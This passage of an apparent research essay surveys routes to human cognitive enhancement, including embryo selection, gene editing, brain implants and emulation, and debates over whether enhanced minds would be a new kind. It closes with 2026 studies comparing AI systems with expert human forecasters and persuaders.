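The researchers then corrected for measurement error. The British test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the result. Its reliability, the share of the variation in results that reflects lasting differences between people, is about 0.61. Dividing the correlation between siblings by the square root of the reliability gives

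0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.46.

For the American children, who took a longer set of tests, the corrected figure is 0.41. The British figure implies a gain of 7.5 points from ten embryos, compared with 5.8 before the correction. The correction is reasonable because genes affect a child's ability and not her luck on a short test, but it assumes that the errors are random.

The bigger problem is that Herasight kept the details of its score secret for commercial reasons. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed them. The editor accepted it, but noted that other researchers cannot verify how much the score predicts. The company did publish the same analysis for a weaker score that anyone can build from public data, and reported the same pattern.

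*What do polygenic scores really predict*, a King's College London study, found a much larger loss of predictive power between siblings. About half of the prediction for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. If Herasight's score lost half its strength in this way, selecting from ten embryos would add about 4 points. The results may differ partly because the London researchers included educational outcomes, which depend heavily on family background. Herasight left years of schooling out of its data for this reason.

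The geneticist Alexander Gusev made the best-known case against selecting embryos for IQ in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which uses older data. He starts from an estimate that common genetic variants can explain at most 14 percent of the differences in IQ between siblings. The square root of 0.14 is 0.37, which gives a maximum gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. The polygenic score he considered current explained 4.9 percent and would add about 3.5 points. He points out that a person's IQ result typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

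Gusev's and Herasight's figures are closer than they seem. Before correction for measurement error, Herasight's score explains about 13 percent of the differences between siblings, just below Gusev's maximum. If the tests used to estimate that maximum were as unreliable as the British test, the same correction would raise it to 23 percent, still above Herasight's corrected 21 percent. Gusev and Herasight mainly disagree about whether a score could already be so near the limit, and nobody outside the company can check.

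A genetic advantage would last, whereas a score change caused by luck disappears the next time someone takes the test. The comparison with an 8-point change on a retest therefore weakens the case for genetic enhancement less than it seems to.

### Side effects and ancestry

In 2021, the economist Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that selecting embryos for one trait can change others. They gave the example of embryos selected for more years of education, which would also have a higher risk of bipolar disorder. The Infinitesimal estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos this way could multiply the risk by about 1.4. If 10 in a thousand children would otherwise develop the disorder, that would mean 14 in a thousand.

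Turley and colleagues also warned that a score may predict less well for a child raised in a different environment from the people in the original data. Most UK Biobank volunteers were born before 1970, and a child born in 2027 will have very different schooling from theirs.

In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 survey on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who declares a conflict of interest, says the worry about side effects is exaggerated. He argues that parents whose daughter got into Harvard would not be upset to learn that clever children have a slightly higher risk of anorexia, so they should not object when selection produces the same combination. This argument is good when the benefit is large and the risk small, but weaker for a gain of a few IQ points, especially if the family has a history of anorexia.

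Herasight looked for side effects among 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly beneficial associations, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It found no significant link with autistic symptoms. But the children were nine or ten, and most people with bipolar disorder develop it later. This part of the study also did not compare siblings.

The scores also work less well for some families than others. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* notes that nearly all the research has used people of Western European ancestry. Scores usually rely on markers near the variants that affect a trait, and a marker that predicts the trait well in one population may predict it poorly in another. Among American children, Herasight's score kept 66 percent of its strength for children of African ancestry and 59 percent for children of East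 Asian ancestry. If the same losses applied between siblings, 7 points would fall to 4.6 and 4.1 points respectively.

Professional bodies remain opposed to polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors should not yet use it clinically. American companies can still sell it, and Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents use it. Britain does not allow clinics to select embryos using these scores.

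### Many generations in a laboratory

Ordinary selection could not produce the people tsvibt hopes for, who would be seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above average. At 7 points a generation, reaching that level would take fifteen generations, or about 450 years, even if the gain never shrank.

Repeated selection would produce those generations in the laboratory. Scientists would take cells from several donors, turn them into eggs and sperm, make embryos and choose the ones with the highest scores. They would then make new eggs and sperm from those embryos' cells and repeat the process, without anyone being born in between. Each round would combine favourable variants from different embryos, so the scores could rise well above the best in the original group.

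In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos once would add 11.5 IQ points. Five rounds would add up to 65 points and ten rounds up to 130, though they expected diminishing returns to keep the real gains below these figures. They assumed that the predictable differences between embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, well above the 4.6 that an *r* of 0.43 implies. With a standard deviation of 4.6, each round would add about 7 points, and ten rounds would add at most 70.

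These figures go far beyond the evidence. Researchers estimate the effects of variants by studying ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the effects still add up in someone with far more favourable variants than anyone alive. The predictions would also get worse with each round of selection, because mixing DNA separates some markers from the variants they stand for. Scientists would have to keep correcting the score without being able to test the chosen embryos' intelligence.

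The main practical obstacle is making the eggs. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly regards lab-grown eggs and sperm as a priority because IVF produces so few embryos, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but human eggs are harder. In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University put nuclei from skin cells into donated eggs and got them to shed some of their chromosomes. About 9 percent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method would not solve the shortage anyway, because each attempt uses up a donated egg. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who pioneered the work in mice, thought in 2025 that lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away.

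Repeated selection needs much more than one successful egg. Gwern expects that it might take decades to control every step reliably and that the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. At that price, developers would probably make a few lines of embryos for many customers, who would raise children genetically unrelated to them. Parents could add their own genes by crossing a selected line with their own eggs or sperm, but this would lose much of the gain. The law is another barrier, since Britain, for example, does not permit fertility treatment with lab-grown eggs or sperm.

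### Editing many genes

Gene editing would let parents keep their own embryo and change its DNA directly. The gain would not depend on how many embryos they had, and an editor could add a variant that neither parent carried.

A simple model suggests how many edits it would take. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, each is present in half of all gene copies, and together they explain 35 percent of the differences in IQ. The variance of IQ is 15² = 225, and 35 percent of that is about 79. If one favourable copy adds *a* points, each variant contributes *a*²/2 to the variance, so

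10,000 × *a*²/2 = 79, and *a* ≈ 0.13.

Matching the 7-point gain from embryo selection would take about 56 successful edits, and reaching tsvibt's target would take about 830. An average embryo has around 10,000 unfavourable copies in this model, so there would be enough places to edit.

Choosing the right places to edit is hard. A genetic marker can help predict intelligence without affecting it, just as a school tie can help predict exam results without improving them. Editing such a marker would not raise intelligence. If only one edit in five hit a variant that matters, a gain of 7 points would take 280 edits, and the 224 that missed might have unpredicted effects.

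Safety becomes more difficult as the number rises. If every edit had a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, 56 edits would harm 43 percent of children:

1 − 0.99⁵⁶ ≈ 0.43.

To keep the overall risk below 1 percent with 830 edits, each edit would have to be safe about 79,999 times out of 80,000.

Today's experiments involve far fewer edits. The older form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and embryos often repair the cut badly, losing large pieces of a chromosome. Base editing changes a single letter without cutting both strands. Fanpage.it's *Prima modifica genetica di precisione di due geni in embrioni umani* reports that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used base editing on one gene linked to cholesterol and another that controls fetal haemoglobin. In some embryos they edited both genes at once. They found a few small unintended insertions and deletions,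 but not the large losses that the older method had caused.

Embryos that received the editor as a protein kept developing normally for several days, but those that received it as RNA, which carries instructions for making the protein, soon stopped developing. The researchers say clinical use is still far off. Neither gene is related to intelligence, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the tool is safe than that it could produce smarter children.

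The law blocks clinical use of embryo editing in most places. Since 2015, the US Congress has used spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Britain bans such pregnancies. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In May 2025, an industry alliance and two scientific societies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. Several start-ups are nevertheless preparing for legal embryo editing, though mainly to prevent disease.

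### Faster connections to the brain

A brain–computer interface might help an adult without changing her genes. Electrodes pick up neural activity, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements, sounds or words.

The best results come from people who have lost the ability to move or speak. In 2025, researchers at two University of California campuses, Berkeley and San Francisco, reported that a woman who could not speak had communicated at 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. One choice among 1,024 words carries at most 10 bits, so her rate was at most

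47.5 / 60 × 10 ≈ 8 bits per second.

The true rate was probably nearer 4 bits per second, since English words are predictable and the software made mistakes. She reached 91 words a minute when she chose from only 50 set phrases, but those phrases carried much less information. In research first released in 2025 by BrainGate, a group of American laboratories and hospitals, other volunteers typed by trying to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. The fastest typed 110 characters a minute, or just under 2 bits per second at one bit a character. Neuralink's first patient moved a cursor at 8 bits per second in 2024, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using an ordinary mouse.

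These brain implants can transform a paralysed person's life, but none of them is faster than a good typist. If Zheng and Meister are right about the limit of 10 bits per second, more electrodes will not raise the rate. They predict that Elon Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at that speed, so he could use a telephone instead.

In 2025, the company Paradromics reported reading more than 200 bits per second from an implant in sheep. Its researchers played sequences of tones and used activity in the brain's hearing areas to work out which tones the sheep had heard. That is an impressive result for the electrodes, but because the information came from the tones, it does not show that a sheep or a person can make 200 bits' worth of choices in a second.

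Jiang thinks the brain may plan faster than the body can act. If so, an implant might carry thoughts that people never express. An architect might imagine a whole building before she can describe one room, and if software could read that image, she could share it far faster than by speaking. But the image may be less detailed than it seems to her. People who say they can picture a scene clearly often cannot answer simple questions about it.

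Implants that connect parts of the brain to one another, as tsvibt suggests, would avoid this bottleneck if it lies only in producing decisions and actions. They would need far more connections than today's devices have. The brain's two hemispheres communicate through about 200 million axons, while Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. A 2011 survey by the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that pace, going from a thousand electrodes to 200 million would take more than 120 years. A well-funded company might go faster, but surgeons would still have to insert the wires without damaging the brain.

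### Emulating a brain

Whole-brain emulation has made progress with very small brains. In 2024, an international team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Other researchers built a simplified computer model from such a diagram, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But separate software turned the model's commands into leg movements, and nobody has shown that the model learns or remembers as a fly does.

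A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. In 2024, scientists at Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes of storage. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping it at the same resolution would take about 1.7 million petabytes. Storage may get cheap enough, but a map still leaves out the slower chemical processes that tsvibt worries about, and a complete wiring diagram would not by itself show how to run the brain.

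### Waiting for the children to grow up

Embryo selection would take decades to produce smarter researchers, while AI developers can train and release a better system within months. When he announced his company's new score, Nucleus founder Kian Sadeghi wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." Parents who chose an embryo that month could have a child in 2027. If she became a researcher and started productive work at 31, as Jones found was typical of great innovators in 2000, she would begin in 2058.

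Stronger methods would take longer. If Hayashi is right that scientists will be able to grow human eggs and sperm in 2032, and repeated selection takes only another three years to develop, the first children might be born in 2036 and start their careers in about 2067. AI might speed up the laboratory work, but it can't make children grow up faster. A careful developer would also want to see whether the first few grew up healthy before making thousands more, which could add another decade or two.

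Some of these children would contribute earlier, since a person with a far higher IQ than anyone alive today might finish her education at 15. But saving ten years would not close a gap of this size. Adults could benefit from an implant much sooner, but no existing implant makes a healthy person more intelligent.

Supporters of enhancement, including Yudkowsky, reply that people could slow AI down. Governments could allow useful narrow systems but forbid attempts to build superintelligence, which would give enhancement more time. On the schedule above, though, the restrictions would have to last about four decades, through ten American presidential elections, and hold in every country able to build such a system. Vinge's argument about competition applies here too.

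A delay that long would also give ordinary researchers forty more years to work on AI safety, with better tools and perhaps many more colleagues. The case for waiting for a cleverer generation therefore depends on some parts of the problem being too hard for them, however long they have. tsvibt and Yudkowsky may well be right that such parts exist, but if they are wrong, most of the benefit would come from the delay itself.

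## Whether enhanced people would be a new kind of intelligence

Enhanced people who only learned faster would help with problems that researchers run out of time to solve. Other problems might have answers that no ordinary human mind could grasp, and solving those might take a different kind of mind.

Enhanced people could be "a new kind" in at least four ways:

1. They might be a separate biological species.
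2. Their minds might have a different architecture, meaning a different way of storing, processing and sharing what they know.
3. They might understand things that no present human can.
4. They might have a different moral status, so that harming one of them would be a more serious wrong than harming one of us.

The same being can pass one of these tests and fail another. Biologists usually class two populations as separate species if they cannot produce fertile offspring together. Suppose the Martian settlers Rees imagines altered their chromosomes to resist radiation and could no longer have children with people from Earth. They would be a new species, but they might still learn, argue and forget as we do. A woman with artificial wiring in her brain might think in a way nobody had before and still belong to her parents' species.

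### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms that a superhuman mind could take. One of them, a speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times the speed of a brain, it could do four years of doctoral research in three and a half hours, if the research needed no experiments. To such a mind, a cup that fell off a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

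A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller minds that together far outperform any group that exists today. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If one person in 10 billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, like Vinge's strong superhumanity. There are no known examples, so Bostrom explains the idea using people who lack a particular ability. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, although their minds otherwise work normally. They lack specialised circuitry that greater general intelligence would not replace. Perhaps all humans lack the circuitry for other talents that we cannot name.

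Embryo selection does not speed up neurons, so it cannot produce a speed superintelligence. It could increase the number of brilliant people, but their discoveries might not increase in proportion. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, one reader says that there are not a thousand Mozarts today, even though there may be a thousand times as many composers as in his day. He blames the way people organise science and the arts, since nobody can keep up with so much new work. Another reader, who has worked on graphene, thinks the easy discoveries go first. He published one simple experiment and found that each later one had to be far more complicated.

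Whether genetic enhancement could produce a quality superintelligence is less clear. Bostrom expects biological methods to yield relatively weak forms of superintelligence at best, and thinks brain implants are unlikely to produce any form. A brain emulation, however, would become a speed superintelligence once it ran on fast enough hardware, and many copies might form a collective one. Neither speed nor copying would give the emulation new talents; to add them, its programmers would have to work out which parts of the emulated brain to alter.

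### Deutsch's case for universal understanding

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could understand things that humans inherently cannot. He defends this claim, explanatory universality, in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*.

Deutsch starts by arguing that a brain, like a computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so hardware can limit thought only through speed or memory. People can add to both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Deutsch applies this even to love. If someone were born without the part of the brain that makes love possible, a device could send the rest of her brain the signals that part would have sent, and she would feel love.

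The other half of the argument concerns software. Deutsch takes thinking to be the creation of explanations. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking entities, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, so he calls them all people. On this view, an enhanced person could think faster and remember more than we do, but could not be a new kind of thinker.

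Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding something. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word of the language. Someone who carried out an alien's reasoning step by step on paper might similarly fail to understand it. Deutsch could answer that she would understand the reasoning if the program ran in her own brain, or in hardware joined to it. But then she would be an enhanced human. His argument may show that people could become able to understand anything, but not that they already can.

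Limited memory could also limit which theories a person can entertain. A critic in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* points out that a truly universal computer has infinite memory and accepts any program, while a brain has a fixed amount of memory and nobody can wipe and reload it. Bostrom notes that people can hold only about four or five items in mind at once. Paper can store the rest, but a theory might make sense only to someone who can consider twenty parts of it together. Experts partly overcome this by learning to treat several items as one, as a chess player does with a familiar arrangement of pieces, but nobody knows whether that works for every theory.

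Patel says that more than a fifth of American adults are at the lowest level of literacy, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks Deutsch whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, unless they have brain damage. He thinks they are held back by what they have learned so far and what they want to learn, and compares them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study it.

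Patel replies that identical twins adopted by different families still have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggests that some unnoticed trait the twins share, perhaps in their appearance, leads both families to treat them alike. That is possible, but he does not say what the trait is, and genes that affect the brain directly are a simpler explanation. His larger claim could still be true, because genes might affect how fast people learn without affecting what they could learn eventually. But a subject that takes one student five years might take another a hundred, so the slower student would die before understanding it, even if she could understand it in principle.

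### Truths that a brain might never grasp

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In 1989 he defined a type of mind as "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that thing. He thinks humans understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws that combine them. He argues that this method cannot reveal how consciousness arises from the brain, so consciousness has a natural explanation that humans will never understand.

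The premise about consciousness is the doubtful one. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) object in *The end of science?* that McGinn has to know more about consciousness than his own theory allows to be sure that our way of thinking cannot explain it. They also find that his account of how people think has little to do with current cognitive science.

In Prospect, Rees writes that we may be as unaware of some features of reality as a monkey is of the nature of stars and galaxies. Human brains have changed little since our ancestors lived on the savanna, so he finds it remarkable that they can cope with quantum theory. A computer might discover a recipe for a better superconductor, but he thinks computing an answer is different from understanding it. Organic post-humans or machines might get further than we can, but he expects some mysteries to remain even for them.

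The comparison with monkeys assumes that our successors would differ from us in the way we differ from monkeys. But monkeys have no language in which to ask what a star is, while people can at least describe many things they do not understand. Deutsch goes further and attributes the difference between apes and people mainly to software. He guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons.

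### What tools can open up

Boudry and colleagues think that McGinn and others who share his view run together two kinds of failure. People might be unable to form a correct theory of something, or they might have the theory and be unable to picture what it describes. Mathematicians know a great deal about the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. A cube in *n* dimensions has

2ⁿ corners and *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges,

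which gives 8 corners and 12 edges for an ordinary cube, and 16 corners and 32 edges for a tesseract. Nobody needs to imagine a tesseract to get this right. Quantum mechanics is similar, because physicists find it very hard to picture but use it to make extremely accurate predictions.

They also argue against judging human limits by what one unaided brain can do. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and wrongly concluding that creatures used to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. Humans have since come to understand it, although their biology has hardly changed.

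Intuition can improve too. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the solar system as a model of the atom. Each comparison made the next one possible, although physicists eventually found that atoms are not much like solar systems. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit on understanding to make progress slower and more expensive, without ever forcing it to stop.

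They conclude from this that anyone who calls a problem permanently mysterious must show that no possible combination of tools would help. That is too much to require, since nobody can list every future tool. Being able to keep adding tools also does not show that people will eventually understand everything, just as a list of even numbers can go on forever without including an odd one. The history of science is a biased sample as well, because it records the questions people managed to ask. Any questions beyond us would not appear in it as failures.

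Even if Boudry and colleagues are right that human understanding has no absolute limit, increasing difficulty can still stop people in practice. If each new theory took twice as long to learn as the last, students would soon need longer than a lifetime. Enhanced people could then understand things that no ordinary person ever would. Enhancement would help less on McGinn's view, because he defines cognitive closure as a limit on a type of mind. By that definition, Einstein was as unable to grasp the explanation of consciousness as anyone else. Adding 50 points to a child's IQ would not help her grasp it unless it also gave her a new way of forming concepts.

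A mind might also think very differently from ours without being able to represent more of the world. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) separates the claim that humans cannot represent some part of the world from the claim that some ways of representing it are unavailable to us. In quantum mechanics, for example, two different representations give the same predictions. Most physicists describe a quantum state as a list of numbers called a state vector, but they can also use a Wigner function, which resembles an ordinary probability distribution except that it can be negative. An enhanced person with a different cognitive architecture might easily understand a third description that we could never follow, and still make exactly the same predictions as we do.

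### Moderate and radical enhancement

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate enhancement, which raises an important ability to a level within or near what humans can now achieve, from radical enhancement, which raises it far beyond that. He defends some moderate enhancement but thinks people have good reason to refuse the radical kind.

Agar's reason is that people value many activities for more than their results. An amateur runner can learn from a marathon winner and imagine being her, but a motorcycle that covers the course in half an hour means nothing to him as a runner. Agar fears that radical enhancement would cut people off from the experiences and relationships they now care about. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that something valuable to one species may have no value to another.

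By this standard, the 7 IQ points that embryo selection might add are moderate, and tsvibt's target of seven standard deviations is radical. But the boundary could move if each generation added 7 points to the last, because every step would stay close to what people could already do, however large the total became. Agar could fix the boundary at the present human range, but he would then have to tell parents in the tenth generation to refuse a gain no larger than the one their own parents accepted.

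His worry about relationships is more persuasive for adults who change themselves than for children born enhanced. A man who became ten times as clever at 40 might lose interest in his friends and work, but a child born that clever wouldn't be losing anything she already valued, although her parents might find her hard to know.

### Whether cleverer people would count for more

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhanced people would have a higher moral status than ours. He defends the view that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons and answer for what they do is a person, and all persons have equal status. Similarly, a citizen who has studied every party's programme gets one vote, the same as one who has read none.

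Buchanan is more concerned that enhanced people would act as if they had a higher moral status than ordinary people. They might also run an economy too demanding for ordinary people to contribute to. Ordinary people would then need protection, even though their moral status had not changed.

Agar disagreed in a 2013 article. A stone has no moral status, a mouse has some and a person has more. He thought it likely that a further rise in ability could bring a still higher status. He concluded that creating beings with that status would be wrong, because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for them.

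Nobody has described an ability that would give its owner this higher status. Someone who thinks human understanding is limited could reply that we should not expect to be able to describe such an ability, just as a mouse has no idea what personhood is. That reply leaves higher status possible but is no reason to believe in it. Until there is such a reason, Buchanan's view is the better guide, partly because a mistaken belief in higher status could greatly harm ordinary people.

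Enhancement could also lower someone's moral status. In the interview quoted by Mind Matters, Rees points out that self-awareness might depend on flesh-and-blood hardware. If an emulation worked perfectly but felt nothing, many people would say that switching it off did it no harm, however intelligent it was.

### Measuring difference as well as ability

None of the four tests readily separates a better mind from a different one. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) suggests treating every mind as a point in a space whose dimensions include memory, senses and speed. The point's distance from zero measures the mind's overall competence, and its distance from the human point measures how alien the mind is.

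Measuring the distance between two minds can misjudge how alien one is to the other. Suppose an ordinary human's two abilities put them at (3, 4), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from zero. A mind at (6, 8) has the same mixture of abilities at twice the level, and it is 5 units from the human. A mind at (5, 0) is as competent as the human, because it is also 5 units from zero, but it completely lacks one of the two abilities. It is only about 4.5 units from the human, so the measure counts it as less alien than the mind at (6, 8). The angle between the points would be a better test of difference in kind, since the angle from the human is zero for the mind at (6, 8) and 53 degrees for the mind at (5, 0). Nobody yet knows which dimensions to use or how to scale them, so the idea is hard to apply to real minds.

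Limits are easier to check than coordinates. Griffiths traces the human "flavor" of intelligence to three of them: a single lifetime in which to learn, a single brain, and no direct way to copy what it contains. He compares people with machines and does not discuss enhanced people, so the extension to them is not his:

| Limit | Selected child | Person with an implant | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
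| One lifetime | Still applies | Still applies | No longer applies |
| One brain | Still applies | Partly applies | No longer applies |
| No direct copying | Still applies | Applies unless software can translate thoughts | Applies only to what copies learn separately |

### A child chosen for her genes

A girl whose parents chose her embryo for a high IQ score may learn physics faster than her brother would have, but she still has to learn it with one brain, and her children will have to learn it from the beginning. She belongs to the same species as her parents and, if Buchanan is right, has the same moral status as everyone else. All this would be equally true at an IQ of 205. If she also lived longer, hers would still be a human life, though she might sensibly spend more years exploring before settling into a career because, as Griffiths notes, new information is worth more to someone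 with longer to use it.

The limits Griffiths describes cannot fully settle whether an enhanced person would be a new kind of intelligence, since he says they apply to every animal. A chimpanzee also has one brain and one life, and most people would call its mind a different kind from ours. So losing the limits is good evidence of a new kind of mind, but keeping them is weaker evidence that the kind hasn't changed. Choosing among one couple's embryos adds no new genetic variants, so it is very unlikely to produce a new kind of mind. One would be less unlikely after hundreds of genetic edits. Bostrom observes that fairly small changes in brain size and wiring separate us from other apes, and nobody knows whether another change of that sort is possible.

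### A person with a high-bandwidth implant

An implant that gave a lawyer instant access to every case ever decided would relax the limit of having one brain, but a phone already does so to some extent. Bostrom asks why anyone would send the information through an implant when the eyes can already take in a great deal and the slow part is making sense of it.

An implant that let two people share thoughts directly, without words, would be a bigger change. Since no two brains are wired alike, it would need translation software, which Bostrom thinks might have to be about as intelligent as a person. With a fast enough link, it might become unclear whether the pair were two minds or one, since a single brain also consists of two linked halves. The linked pair would be a new architecture, although both people would still have human bodies and lose what they knew when they died.

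### An emulation

On its first day, an emulation running at normal speed would have much the same mind as the person whose brain it copied. But if it ran 10,000 times as fast, it could live through 80 years of experience in about three days, and its owner could copy it along with everything it had learned. These differences make it a new kind of mind by Griffiths's criterion, even though its circuits are designed to work exactly as a brain's do.

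The copies would still have some human limits. Bostrom expects that early emulations could not easily swap memories. If a hundred copies of a surgeon each spent a year in a different hospital, they might have to teach one another what they had learned, as surgeons do now.

Speed alone would also not let an emulation understand anything that the original person could never understand. A child with hundreds of edited genes, by contrast, might understand more than either of them and still have all three of Griffiths's limits.

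Copying people also makes the concept of moral status harder to apply. In the interview quoted by Mind Matters, Rees asks which of many copies would be you, and whether you would be happy to be destroyed once a copy existed. If the copies are conscious, Buchanan's threshold suggests that each is a person with the same status as anyone else. A woman who made a million copies of herself could then outvote a large city, even though each copy had only one vote.

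## What AI systems of 2026 show about human limits

AI systems already work fast and are easy to copy, though nobody has yet run a human mind as software. In 2026, researchers compared AI systems with experts in several kinds of work. The results bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that few real tasks are like chess, where speed lets a machine far outperform people. They used forecasting and persuasion as test cases, and expected AI to gain no meaningful advantage over trained people in either.

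### Forecasting

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest of about fifty questions each season, called the Metaculus Cup. In July 2026 its users gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer round, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won it on 5 September, the first time an AI had done so. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants earned the most points by staying close to the right answer for longest.

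The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitical events and trained people, particularly teams, whereas the Cup ranks entrants individually, covers many other subjects, and does not necessarily attract the world's best forecasters. Luck also matters a great deal with so few questions. Only two of the ten best people in the spring round were in the top ten again midway through the summer.

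A separate tournament comes much closer. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' answers so the bots can't copy them. In the scores below, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
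| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and says the difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Four professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

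The spring tournament compared the teams on 99 questions. Its margin of error ranged from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. Halving that range would take about 400 questions. Metaculus produced each team's forecast by combining its members' separate forecasts, for example by taking the median on a yes-or-no question. People who argued with one another before answering might do better or worse.

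As of December 2026, the forecasting prediction still stands, but only just. Narayanan and Kapoor made it because they think human forecasters are already close to the limit set by chance. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off near zero. If the scores keep rising, trained people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects a decisive answer by July 2028.

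Some people think AI has already caught up on another test, ForecastBench. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But the superforecasters last answered questions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human record. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

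Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects what other people think will happen. The test gives AI systems this price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants did worse than they would have by repeating the price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entrants. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either. These results fit the view that little avoidable error remains, but there may also be too few results yet to detect a small advantage.

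People still seem to be better than AI systems at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says AI systems did much worse on these about a year earlier. Experts thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

Even if AI forecasters were only as accurate as human ones, they would still be much cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A charity that couldn't afford a team of superforecasters could use the AI before making each grant.

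### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group discussed a neutral subject instead, which showed how much ratings would change without persuasion.

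The human persuaders were skilled and had plenty of help. Some were the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could talk to the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The 19 canvassers had typically already held about 10,000 conversations. Top performers could win up to £1,000.

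| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The AI's own effect varied a little between comparisons, so the two columns do not always add up to the same figure.)

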